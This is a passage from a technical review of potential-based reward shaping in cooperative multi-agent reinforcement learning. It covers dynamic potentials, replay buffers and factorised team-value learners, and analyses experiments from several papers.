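| 3 and 5.5 | A single outcome, with cooperation increasingly diluted by randomness |

At η = 1.5 the defecting outcome has disappeared, and the starting policy no longer matters. A designer whose learners explore in this way may not need a potential to select the equilibrium, and would find it hard to use one because the effect of the starting policy soon fades.

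More exploration doesn't always favour the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, it weakens a tendency to defect that leaves the agents worse off. But in the coordination game, it makes the partner less predictable in a state where a mismatch carries a penalty of 20, and raising ε above 0.1 removes the stable coordinated behaviour whatever values the tables start with. Comparisons of potentials should therefore use the same exploration schedule in every condition, so that the effects of exploration aren't mixed with those of the potential.

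The equation for z also implies that a fixed potential has no effect on selection when the critic learns much faster than the actor, as Geng and colleagues assume. The values are then accurate before the policy has moved much, and shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the values of both actions, so D and the whole path of z stay the same. A potential can move such agents into another basin only if their policies change before the values are accurate. Actor-critic learners with a fast critic should therefore respond less to a potential than the Q-learners in the 2011 experiment, whose choices follow their estimates from the first update.

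## Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential influences Q-learners only through their initial estimates, and this influence fades as the agents correct those estimates. A potential that keeps changing can influence them throughout training. Designers often end up with a changing potential because they compute it from something that is still improving, such as the agents' value estimates, human feedback or a second model. The equilibria stay the same, provided that each agent's shaping reward on leaving a state subtracts the same potential value that was used when the agent entered it.

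### The dynamic form

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, make the potential a function of both state and time:

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent entered s and t' is the time at which it enters s'. Suppose a run of play passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … at times t₀, t₁, t₂, …. The shaped return is then

Σ γʲ(r_j + γΦ(s_{j+1}, t_{j+1}) − Φ(s_j, t_j)) = Σ γʲr_j − Φ(s₀, t₀), summing over j = 0, 1, 2, ….

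The later potentials still cancel because both terms for a state use its potential at the time the agent entered it, even if the potential has changed since. The 2012 proof doesn't cover the end of the sum. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* supplies the missing conditions, which are the same as for a fixed potential.

Shaping therefore subtracts Φ_i(s₀, t₀) from agent i's return under every joint policy, so the Nash equilibria are unchanged, as in the static case. The starting potential may differ between episodes, but the agents' actions during an episode can't change it. The potential also doesn't have to converge, although some earlier researchers had assumed that an agent couldn't converge until its shaping reward did.

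The argument requires a starting potential that doesn't depend on the policies being compared. Suppose the designer sets Φ(s₀, t₀) to an accurate estimate of the value of the agent's current policy. Each policy's shaped return is then its value minus itself, which is zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against claiming invariance for the original problem whenever the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or policy. This is stricter than necessary for returns, because the later potentials cancel however they are computed. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the starting potential the same fixed value in every episode, such as zero.

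### Using the newest potential for both terms

The timing is easy to get wrong in code. A program that stores only the newest version of Φ will use it for both terms, and the cancellation then fails. For example, in the coordination game with γ = 1, the states on the route s1, s2, s4 might have potentials of 5, 10 and 15 when the agents enter them, and 8, 4 and 9 by the time they leave.

| Move | Potential of the new state | Potential of the old state, on entry | Potential of the old state, newest | Correct shaping reward | Shaping reward from the newest version |
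|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2 | 10 | 5 | 8 | +5 | +2 |
| s2 to s4 | 15 | 10 | 4 | +5 | +11 |
| s4 to the end | 0 | 15 | 9 | −15 | −9 |
| Total | | | | −5 | +4 |

The correct total is −Φ(s1, t₀). The other total is 9 higher because, while the agents were in those states, the first potential rose by 3 and the other two each fell by 6.

The error depends on the route. If the potentials of the other states stay at 0, the faulty totals are −2 when the agents mismatch and −8 on the safe branch. Adding the faulty totals to the original payoffs of 10, −10 and 9 makes matching worth 14, mismatching −12 and the safe branch 1. Agent 1 then prefers s2 if its partner matches more than 50% of the time, compared with 95% under the original payoffs.

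Novelty-based potentials are especially prone to this error. A state's novelty falls whenever an agent visits it, so the leftover is always positive and is effectively a bonus for visiting. One remedy is to store the value the agent received on entering a state and subtract the same value when it leaves. Another is to update the potential only between episodes, so that the two versions are the same.

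### Why no starting table has the same effect

Suppose an agent has learned that two actions in a state s, each of which ends the episode, are worth 10 and 7. The designer then raises the potential of s from 0 to 8. Both estimates should fall by 8, but the agent updates each one only when it tries that action. With a learning rate of 0.5, trying the better action once more lowers its estimate from 10 to 6. The agent now prefers the worse action, whose estimate of 7 still reflects the old potential. When it tries that action, the estimate drops to 3, and the agent prefers the better action again. The agent's initial estimates couldn't have caused this temporary switch, because it had already replaced them with accurate ones.

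Devlin and Kudenko prove the point by comparing a shaped agent with an unshaped one whose table starts at the initial potentials. When both first enter a state s' whose potential has changed, the shaped agent's estimate for the action that led there moves by an extra

αγ[Φ(s', t') − Φ(s', t₀)],

where α is the learning rate. The estimates for the other actions don't move, so the two agents may now rank the actions differently.

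Their calculation rules out one particular starting table, but if the later potentials are random, no starting table works. In two runs with identical experiences but different potentials, a shaped agent ends up with different estimates. An unshaped agent would have the same estimates in both runs, whatever table it started with. Resetting the table after each change wouldn't help, since the agent would lose what it had learned.

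These reorderings are temporary for a single agent that meets the usual conditions for convergence, but they may have a lasting effect in a team. While agent 1 tries the worse action, its partner learns from that behavior, and the two may settle into a different equilibrium.

### The 2012 experiments

Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem with potentials that carry no useful information and never settle. They began with a single Q-learner in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 per step and earned 100 at the goal. In one condition, each cell received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the potential was random between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. The agent learned the 41-step route with or without shaping. Both random potentials slowed learning, but the one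 between 0 and 50 slowed it more than the one that drew the agent away from the goal, since moving away from the goal is sometimes correct in a maze.

They then used the coordination game with a safe payoff of 5, which lowers agent 1's threshold for going to s2 to 75%. Each agent drew its own random potentials, which ranged from 0 to 50 in every state in the uniform condition. In the biased condition, the potentials ranged from 35 to 50 in s5, which the agents reach if their actions don't match, and from 0 to 15 elsewhere.

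Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Both shaped groups learned to coordinate more often, and neither ever settled on mismatching. The teams that didn't coordinate took the safe branch.

The code almost certainly included the final deduction, because the agents did not learn to mismatch. Without that deduction, agents in the biased condition would have kept an average of 42.5 at s5 and 7.5 at s4. Ignoring the small discount, mismatching would then have been worth about 32.5, compared with 17.5 for matching, and the agents would probably have learned to mismatch.

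Unshaped teams did far worse here than in the 2011 experiment, where 72% of them coordinated, even though the lower safe payoff should have made coordination more attractive. The two experiments used quite different learners:

| | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe payoff | 9 | 5 |
| Matching rate above which s2 is better for agent 1 | 95% | 75% |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.5 |
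| Exploration rate | Not stated | 0.3, multiplied by 0.99 after each episode |
| Training episodes | 100,000 | 500 |
| Unshaped teams settled | After about 29,000 episodes | Within 250 episodes |
| Unshaped teams that coordinated | 72% | Under 10% |

(The 2012 paper equates its 500 episodes with 15,000 action choices. At three choices per episode, as in 2011, that would be 5,000 episodes.)

The high learning rate and the rapid loss of exploration probably explain most of the gap. Before the agents have agreed on an action at s2, going there is worth about 0, while the safe branch is worth 5. An agent with a learning rate of 0.5 learns a low value for s2 after only a few mismatches, and it soon stops exploring. But several settings changed at once, and no experiment separates their effects. The unshaped success rate in this game depends on the learners as much as on the payoffs, so a result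 from one set of learners is a poor baseline for another.

### Why uninformative potentials helped

Surprisingly, random potentials improved the team's performance, even when they were biased towards mismatching. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to altered exploration, which the potentials could have caused in two ways.

The potentials add noise to the agents' estimates. The difference between two independent draws from 0 to 50 has a standard deviation of about 20, so with a learning rate of 0.5 a typical shaping reward moves an estimate by about 10. Coordinating is worth only 5 more than the safe branch, so agent 1 will sometimes estimate that the safe branch is worse than s2 and try s2 again, even after its ordinary exploration has faded. An agent abandons an action only after its estimate of that action has dropped, so the estimates of unused actions drift downwards and switching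 becomes rarer. This may explain why the teams settled even though the noise never stopped.

The potentials also make the agents optimistic. On average, the uniform potentials have the same effect as starting every action's estimated value at 25. No payoff in the game exceeds 10, so the agents lower their estimate of each action they try and move on to the others. In the biased condition, the average is 7.5 in most states, still above the safe payoff of 5.

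Two control conditions would separate these explanations. A constant potential of 25 in every state, with zero at the end, would produce only the optimism, and random potentials between −25 and 25 would produce only the noise. If either worked as well as the original, a designer could get the same benefit from a different starting table or exploration schedule and wouldn't need shaping.

In this game, potentials that contained no knowledge also helped the team coordinate, and so did potentials that recommended the wrong outcome. This weakens the common argument that the knowledge in a potential was useful because the shaped team coordinated more often than an unshaped one. A fairer comparison is with teams given random potentials of the same range and average.

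### Arbitrary rewards as advice

People often find it easier to reward good moves than to assign a number to every state. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, claimed to convert any such reward into a dynamic potential with the usual guarantee. If R^e(s, a) is the expert's reward for taking action a in state s, the agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a) alongside its ordinary one:

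Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R^e(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)],

where β is a learning rate. It receives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) as its shaping reward, with each term taken at the appropriate time. Once Φ has settled, the bracket averages zero, so the average shaping reward is

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = R^e(s, a).

The agent ends up receiving the expert's reward itself, which was the purpose of the method. But this means the method can't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because if the advice can be any reward, some advice will change it.

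Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the 2015 proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Because the potential depends on the action, an agent must add it back to its learned values before choosing an action. The learned values differ from the true ones by the current potential Φ_t(s, a), but the proof adds back the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), which is right only for the first action of training. If the designer starts Φ at zero, the initial potential is zero, so adding it back seems unnecessary. The 2012 theorem doesn't have this problem, because its potentials depend on state and time but not on the action.

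Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a 2 × 2 grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an expert who pays 1 for every move away from it. An agent next to the goal can finish and collect 1. If it also receives the expert's reward, it can instead step away and back forever, which is worth

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10.

The agents trained with the 2015 method failed to learn the shortest route, even with much more initial exploration. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only good advice.

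Adding back the current potential restored the optimal policy, but even with good advice on the same grid, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Rewarding an action makes its Φ more and more negative. The agent then adds back a more negative number than the one used in its earlier shaping rewards, which discourages the action the expert recommended.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, doesn't change the reward. The agent learns Q from the original reward, learns Φ as before, and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 during training. With good advice, PIES sped up learning on this grid, on a 20 × 20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. It also found the optimal policy on the small grid when the advice was bad. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast ξ fell based on the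 quality of the advice. On the small grid, it reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance.

PIES is attractive for teams because it never changes the agents' rewards, so there is no shaped game whose equilibria need checking. The advice can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach, because it guides their behaviour early in training. The published experiments involve only single agents, so how well this would work in teams is unknown.

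### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule to convert exploration bonuses to a potential-based form. In the basic version, the agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of an N-step episode, when the method deducts F_n/γ^(N−1−n) for each bonus F_n received at step n. The discounted bonuses and deductions therefore sum to zero, whatever the agent did.

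Waiting until the end to cancel the bonuses lets them guide exploration for longer, because the longer the delay, the longer a step-by-step learner takes to discover that they bring no net gain. But the deductions can become enormous. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. A more general version lets the designer choose when to cancel each bonus, as long as the deduction cancels it in full and never comes before it. With a delay of ten steps, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of only about 1.11.

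Forbes and colleagues also point out that if the bonuses are always positive, the agent at first learns that states near the end of an episode are bad. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus reduces this effect. Their proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. This is true of most novelty bonuses but not of empowerment, a bonus for states from which the agent's future actions have a large influence.

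The proof is about optimal policies, but full repayment by every agent also preserves a team's equilibria from the starting state.

A learner may still fail to account for the deduction that cancels a shaping bonus. Suppose γ = 1 and two routes lead to the same state, but only one carries a bonus of 4. At the end of the episode, the agent loses 4 if it took that route and nothing if it took the other. The theorem holds for these returns, but a Q-table learner with one-step updates never estimates them correctly. It has only one set of estimates for the state where the routes meet, so it passes the same average deduction back to both, and the route with the bonus keeps its full advantage of 4 however long the agent trains. The agent can avoid this by learning from whole-episode returns or by including the amount still to be deducted in its state.

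### Replaying old experience

Many deep-learning agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the potential changes during training, the buffer soon contains transitions collected under several versions of the potential.

Leaving stored shaping rewards unchanged when the potential changes can mislead the learner. Suppose that, for the state with two final actions worth 10 and 7, the buffer contains examples of the better action from when the potential was 8 and of the worse action from when it was 0. The stored rewards are then 2 and 7. Each was correct when it was stored, but an agent that trains on this buffer prefers the worse action until newer examples replace the old ones.

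Recomputing only part of the reward is no better. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this mistake from recomputing both terms with the current potential. Recomputing both gives every stored transition the same fixed potential, so the static theorem applies until the next update. In the example, the rewards become 2 and −1 under a potential of 8, or 10 and 7 under a potential of 0, and the better action has the higher reward in both cases.

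This recommendation is consistent with the earlier warning about using the newest potential for both terms, because that warning applies to agents learning from a live episode. Such an agent has already received a reward based on the old potential, so its next reward must subtract that same potential. Relabeling a whole buffer replaces the earlier reward too, so there is no old potential left to subtract.

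Each update to the potential makes the agents' estimates out of date. The theorem guarantees that the equilibria stay the same after each update, but not that the agents can learn fast enough to keep up. Updating the potential less often gives them more time to correct their estimates.

### Learned shaping in teams

*MARS-RA* uses changing potentials to divide credit among robots. At each step, a large multimodal model estimates from the camera images of two robots at a time which one is contributing more to the team. A statistical model of the kind used to rate chess players turns these comparisons into a score for each robot. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1 and used as the robots' potentials.

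The paper cites the 2015 claim about arbitrary rewards to support this design, but the design doesn't need it. The model scores images taken before the robots act, so the potentials don't depend on the robots' next actions. The formula uses each score at the right time and sets the potential to zero in final states, so the 2012 theorem is enough. The robots are trained with MAPPO, a policy-gradient method for teams that learns from fresh experience and so avoids the problems of a replay buffer.

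A robot whose battery runs out leaves the task and returns after a random delay, and its own actions drain the battery. If the program stops giving shaping rewards while the robot is away, the robot keeps the potential it had on leaving and later gives back the one it has on returning. It would then gain by leaving with a high potential and returning with a low one. The program can remove this incentive by setting the robot's potential to zero while it is away and applying the usual deduction when it leaves and addition when it returns.

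In simulation, MARS-RA succeeded in 52% of attempts at getting two robots through a doorway, 68% at herding sheep with three robots and 46% at collecting balls with four. The other methods, including MAPPO without shaping, all stayed below 50%. One of them used the multimodal model's direct scores for each robot as potentials. Its results were lower and less stable than MARS-RA's, which suggests that the comparisons produced a better potential. Success rates can't show whether the shaped teams reached a different equilibrium or only learned faster within the 50 million training steps.

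*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) is much more pessimistic about learned shaping. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and each trained its own neural network to produce an extra reward from its local observations and actions. They averaged −24.20, about the same as independent agents without the extra networks (−23.19). MAPPO, which uses information about the whole team during training, averaged 1.92.

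These results don't apply to potential-based shaping, because the networks output arbitrary rewards with no later deduction to offset them. They also don't establish a fundamental limit on decentralised learning, since they come from one design, one task and three random seeds. The paper describes the 1.01-point deficit against the independent agents as an improvement, and does the same with landmark coverage, which was 7.5% lower. The scores are also hard to interpret. The task's own reward consists of negative distances and collision penalties, so it can never be positive, and MAPPO's score of 1.92 must include hand-designed bonuses. A useful follow-up would have each agent learn a potential instead of an arbitrary reward, and score every method on the task's own reward.

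## Learners with a factorised team value or a shared critic

Instead of tables, large teams usually train either a factorised value function or a separate policy for each agent using a shared critic. In both cases a neural network must learn how much shaping subtracts from each state's value, and some common networks can't represent that amount. Many team value functions also fit the payoffs so crudely that the learner misses the best joint action, and a potential corrects this only if it acts at the right time.

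### Team values built from individual utilities

The value Q(s, u) of a joint action u = (u₁, …, u_n) is hard to store because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. It is also hard to use, because each agent knows only its own history τ_i of observations and actions. VDN and QMIX therefore build the team value, Q_tot, from a utility Q_i(τ_i, u_i) for each agent. Letting each agent act on its own utility works if the individual choices together form the team's greedy choice:

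argmax Q_tot(τ, u) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Q_n(τ_n, u_n)).

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. VDN's sum of utilities always satisfies it. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that QMIX's mixing network also satisfies it, because the network's weights are never negative. An agent that maximises its own utility therefore can't lower the team's estimated value.

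However, IGM does not guarantee that the estimate itself is correct. Ties can also prevent coordination. At s2 in the coordination game, an additive fit to uniformly random play assigns zero to every joint action, so both agents are indifferent and may well choose mismatched actions. More generally, Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-payoff game as a single decision problem over joint actions preserves the best value but loses information about which of several best joint actions the agents will select.

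### Whether the network can absorb the potential

Once the agents have learned the shaped values, the target for Q_tot is Q(s, u) − Φ(s) instead of Q(s, u). Subtracting Φ(s) lowers the value of every joint action in a state by the same amount, so the best joint action doesn't change, but the network still has to reproduce the shift.

Potential-based shaping lowers the team value by Φ(s), and QMIX can represent this change exactly. During training, separate networks take the full state as input and produce the weights and biases of the mixing network. The weights can't be negative, but the final bias can take any value, so lowering it by Φ(s) lowers the team value by the same amount without changing the agents' utilities.

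VDN has no such bias. If Φ(s) is a sum of parts that each depend on one agent's history, each utility can absorb its own part. This condition holds automatically if every agent sees the whole state. It fails if, say, each of two agents sees only whether it has reached its own landmark, and the potential is B when both have arrived and 0 otherwise. With the four combinations equally common, the closest VDN can get is this:

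| Agents at their landmarks | Potential | Closest sum of individual parts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −B/4 | B/4 |
| One | 0 | B/4 | −B/4 |
| Both | B | 3B/4 | B/4 |

The leftover affects the previous decision. On entering a state s', the team receives the full γΦ(s'), but VDN's estimate of that state deducts only the closest sum of per-agent terms. So even though the shaping reward is correct, the learning target keeps a bonus of γB/4 for moves that end with both agents or neither at their landmarks, and a penalty of the same size for moves that end with only one there. More training doesn't remove these terms as long as the mix of states stays the same.

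The potential of the current state causes less trouble. Under one fixed set of policies, an agent's action depends only on its history, so the error in fitting this potential has the same average for each of that agent's actions. A replay buffer mixes data from many policies, which can make these averages differ.

A designer who uses VDN can choose a potential that splits into individual parts, or add a bias that depends on the full state during training. The agents don't need the bias after training because it doesn't depend on their actions. Son and colleagues' QTRAN already has a term of this kind. A separate state-value network corrects the gap between the team value and the sum of utilities, and it isn't used to choose actions.

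### The action an additive fit prefers

Son and colleagues use a small matrix game to show where VDN and QMIX fail. Two agents with a common payoff each choose from three actions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Each method trained for 20,000 steps with every action chosen at random, so that lack of exploration couldn't explain a failure. QTRAN found (A, A). VDN and QMIX both settled on joint actions worth 0.

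The failure of VDN follows from how an additive fit works. If the agents choose independently, the least-squares fit gives each action a utility equal to its average payoff in the data, up to a constant. Suppose the partner plays A with probability q. Action A then averages 8q − 12(1 − q) = 20q − 12, while B and C average −12q, so the fit prefers A only if

20q − 12 > −12q, that is, when q > 3/8.

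With uniform data, q = 1/3. The averages are then about −5.3 for A and −4 for each of the others, so VDN gets the wrong answer however much data it has.

Ordinary exploration doesn't solve this problem. A partner whose greedy action is B or C plays A at most a third of the time, whatever its exploration rate ε. A partner whose greedy action is A plays it with probability 1 − 2ε/3, which exceeds 3/8 whenever ε < 15/16. So once both agents favour A, or both avoid it, they continue to do so.

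The monotonicity constraint, the usual explanation for QMIX's failure, can't alone explain the result in this experiment. The trained team value was about −8 whenever either agent played A and about 0 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 35.6. A team value of 8 at (A, A) and −6 everywhere else is also monotone in the agents' utilities, and its error is only 32. Training therefore stopped at a worse fit than the constraint allows, and the better fit would have led QMIX to choose (A, A).

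With a slightly different matrix, even perfect training fails to select (A, A). *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the payoff of 0 at (B, B) with 3 and the one at (C, C) with 5. The best monotone fit to uniform data now selects (C, C) and has an error of 36.2, while the best fit that selects (A, A) has an error of 45.6.

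### Estimating the value of a state that needs coordination

Factorised learners have an advantage over independent learners when they must decide whether to enter a state such as s2. An independent learner values s2 by what it earns there against a partner that still explores. A factorised learner estimates what the team would earn if every agent acted greedily. Suppose both agents favour the same action at s2, explore independently at rate ε, and have fully fitted their values:

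| Learner | Value given to s2 | Exploration rates at which s2 beats the safe 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10(1 − ε) | below 0.10 |
| VDN | 10(1 − ε²) | below 0.32 |
| QMIX with a perfect fit | 10 | any below 1 |

The coordination game is much easier for a team with a factorised value that has already learned to match than for a pair of independent learners. A potential therefore has less to correct, and results from one kind of learner may not carry over to the other.

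Rashid and colleagues show the difference between VDN and QMIX with a two-step game of the same shape. Agent 1 first chooses between two states. In the first, the reward is always 7. In the second, it is 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. With fully random exploration, VDN valued the best joint action in the second state at 6.51 and so chose the first state. QMIX valued it correctly and chose the second. If the agents favour B and explore at rate ε, the additive fit values this joint action at 8 − 1.5ε². This exceeds 7 when ε is below about 0.82, so VDN then chooses the second state too.

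A potential doesn't correct the mistake at ε = 1. Giving the second state a potential equal to some number B adds γB to the reward for entering it, but VDN's estimate of that state's value then falls by B. After learning converges, the discounted fall cancels the added reward, and the 7 again has the higher estimated value.

### A bonus for success that the team later pays back

Timing matters in the same way in the three-action game. Suppose playing (A, A) leads to a separate state with potential B, from which the episode ends one step later. All other potentials are 0, and γ = 1. The shaped reward for (A, A) is 8 + B, and the deduction of B comes on the next step. Before the agents have learned about that deduction, an additive fit to uniform data gives A an average of

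(8 + B)/3 − 8 = (B − 16)/3,

compared with −4 for the other actions. The fit prefers A if B > 4. A modest potential is therefore enough to make VDN's first fit pick the right action.

The agents then learn that the success state has a value of −B, which removes the bonus from the estimate for (A, A). If b is the part of the bonus still in the estimate, the fit gives A the higher value when the partner plays A with probability above 12/(32 + b). This threshold rises back to 3/8 as b falls to zero, so an agent keeps choosing A only if its partner's probability of playing A has passed 3/8 by then.

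Under fully random exploration the share stays at 1/3, so a potential would have made no lasting difference in Son and colleagues' experiment. A slow exploration schedule can also prevent the bonus from having a lasting effect. If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 20,000 episodes, it takes about 1,300 episodes to drop below 15/16. If the bonus has been cancelled by then, the team returns to avoiding A. Both methods compute their targets with a target network, a copy of the value network that the learner updates only occasionally. This delays the cancellation somewhat, because the bonus stays in the estimates at least until the copy includes the lower value of the success state.

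A replay buffer makes the team's task slightly easier than under the 3/8 rule. Suppose the buffer is full of uniform data when both agents begin to favour A, with ε = 0.1. Even if the whole bonus is later subtracted, an additive fit to the buffer gives A the higher value once about 4% of the data are new, or around 210 episodes in a buffer of 5,000. The overall share of A is then 36%, just below the 3/8 threshold. The threshold falls because the new data are mostly joint successes, so the agents' actions are no longer independent across the buffer.

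*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) exploits the same dependence on data by changing the reward. It first trains a team with a smaller penalty for failed coordination, then restores the full penalty. In the three-action game, uniform data favour A whenever the penalty is below 8, so starting with a penalty that small would give the team a good initial policy. But Shi and colleagues observed that a good initial policy can quickly decay on the harder task because failures fill the replay buffer. Carrying over the old buffer as well as the learned values was critical to preventing this. With both, QMIX learned to catch prey in a task with 16 predators where at least three had to act together, while plain QMIX, QPLEX and WQMIX learned nothing useful.

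The old buffer contains rewards from a different game, which bias the estimates until new data replace them. A fixed potential could provide a similar head start without this bias. Nobody appears to have compared the two.

### Where factorised learners stop

Tao and colleagues provide a test for whether a factorised learner can stay at a given joint action. The greedy action affects the exploration data and sometimes the loss function used in training, so the test holds that action fixed, works out the resulting data and loss, finds the best fit, and checks whether that fit has the same greedy action. If it does, the action is a stable point. It is strongly stable if every best fit selects it, and weakly stable if only some do.

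When VDN agents explore independently, each agent's utilities rank its actions by their average payoff against the partner's noisy play. A joint action is therefore stable if each agent's action is a best response to that play. With little exploration, every deterministic Nash equilibrium at which a deviation strictly loses is stable. In the three-action game, (A, A) is strongly stable, and the four joint actions without A are weakly stable because B and C tie. If one agent favours A and the other favours B, then after a complete refit the agent facing B gives up A and the agent facing A takes it up.

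Shaping leaves the set of stable points unchanged if the network can represent the potential and has fully learned it, because every target then moves by the same amount. The potential can then change only which stable point the team reaches, as with equilibria.

Several methods extend QMIX so that it can represent more payoffs, and Tao and colleagues find that each still has trouble with stable points:

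| Method | Change to QMIX or VDN | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| WQMIX | Gives less weight to joint actions that look worse than the greedy one | For some payoffs, the best joint action isn't stable at any weight |
| QPLEX | Uses a more flexible combination of utilities | The best joint action is stable, but others can be too |
| ResQ | Adds a correction, never positive, to all joint actions except the greedy one | Only the best joint action is stable, but weakly |

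Because its stability is weak, ResQ can reach the best joint action and then leave it. On the matrix with 3 and 5, for example, ResQ can fit every payoff perfectly while its greedy choice moves from (A, A) to a joint action worth 0. A method can guarantee the best outcome only if that outcome is strongly stable and is the method's sole stable point, and none of the three meets this condition.

Tao and colleagues propose an alternative that works in rounds. Each round subtracts the payoff of the previous round's greedy action from all payoffs and clips any negative result to zero. If the first round settles on (C, C), worth 5, the payoffs in the second are 3 at (A, A) and 0 everywhere else, which are easy to fit. A potential could do the subtraction, since it takes the same amount from every joint action, but the subtraction alone wouldn't change any preference. The method depends on the clipping,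 which no function of the state can reproduce because it changes the payoffs of different joint actions by different amounts.

In a predator-prey task that penalised the team 5 when a predator attempted a capture alone, this method performed best, while agents trained with the existing methods avoided capturing prey and earned a reward of about zero. All the methods performed well without the penalty. The rounds add computation, but the third was rarely needed in these tasks.

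### Potentials weighted by a language model

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) combines QMIX with a potential that an operator adjusts in plain language. The operator writes an instruction, for example to avoid collisions, and a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, translates it into weights between 0 and 5 for five hand-designed features. The potential is the weighted sum of these features. In Simple Spread, where three agents must cover three landmarks, the features measure closeness to a landmark, overall coverage, collisions, dispersion and speed.

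The study had two other tasks. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must load food together because no single agent is strong enough. SMAC 3m is a battle between two teams of three marines. Every team trained for 100,000 episodes, with five random seeds per condition. The numbers are success or win rates in percent, with standard deviations:

| Condition | Simple Spread | Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
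| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| New weights every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Weights frozen within long phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

Shaping helped most in foraging, where the unshaped team almost never discovered joint loading. Keddouri and colleagues note that fixed, hand-set weights on the same features would plausibly have worked too, but they didn't run this control. In SMAC 3m there was almost no room for improvement. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that unshaped performance predicts whether changing weights will help or hurt, but they call this a hypothesis because they have only one task at each performance level.

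The collapse in Simple Spread is the most striking result and the hardest to explain. Keddouri and colleagues attribute it to the changing potential, and their derivation shows shaping rewards failing to cancel when the weights change from one step to the next. In the experiment, though, the weights changed only between episodes, so the rewards within each episode could still cancel. Stale rewards in the replay buffer are a real problem, since the buffer held up to 5,000 episodes collected under old weights. But several findings suggest that they aren't the whole story:

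- The shaping reward was only about 5% of the size of the original reward.
- VDN, trained with the same kind of buffer and changing weights, fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%, with standard deviations of about 11 points.
- Smoothing moves the weights a fifth of the way to their new target in each episode, which covers 89% of a change in ten episodes. After a new instruction, the buffer is therefore almost as stale as without smoothing.

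Smoothing reduces rapid fluctuations in the weights, so these fluctuations may matter more than old instructions. However, the results varied erratically with the amount of smoothing. In single runs, moving the weights 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the way towards their new values each episode gave final success rates of 42%, 86%, 57.5% and 85%. A useful control would recompute both terms of every stored shaping reward with the current weights. This would remove the stale rewards completely, and it would take little computation because the features never change.

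A second experiment also lacks a control. Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team with an 80% success rate, fixed the weights to match a new instruction and trained for 5,000 more episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less for all three instructions they tried. They read this as further evidence against changing rewards late in training. But the weights were constant during this training, and a potential that doesn't change over time doesn't alter the best joint policy. No team continued training on its old weights for comparison, so the fine-tuning procedure could just as well have caused the drop.

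The study also doesn't mention whether the final potential is deducted when an episode ends. When Keddouri and colleagues evaluated one fixed policy under ten instructions, its shaped return was 0.5 to 1.3 higher than its original return. A potential that is never negative and ends at zero cannot raise the return, so either the features can make the potential negative or the implementation never deducts the final potential. In the second case, the team keeps a bonus for ending the episode near the landmarks. The study measures success in a similar way, so part of the 12-point gain could come from a change to the game itself.

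### Sampled gradients and critics

Actor-critic teams learn policies directly. Shaping does not change the exact policy gradients, so a potential can affect learning only through the team's estimates of those gradients.

The simplest estimate uses complete returns. After taking action u_t in state s_t, an agent collects a return G_t and adjusts its policy parameters θ in the direction

∇ log π(u_t | τ_t) · G_t.

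Shaping replaces G_t with G_t − Φ(s_t). The added term has no effect on average, because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

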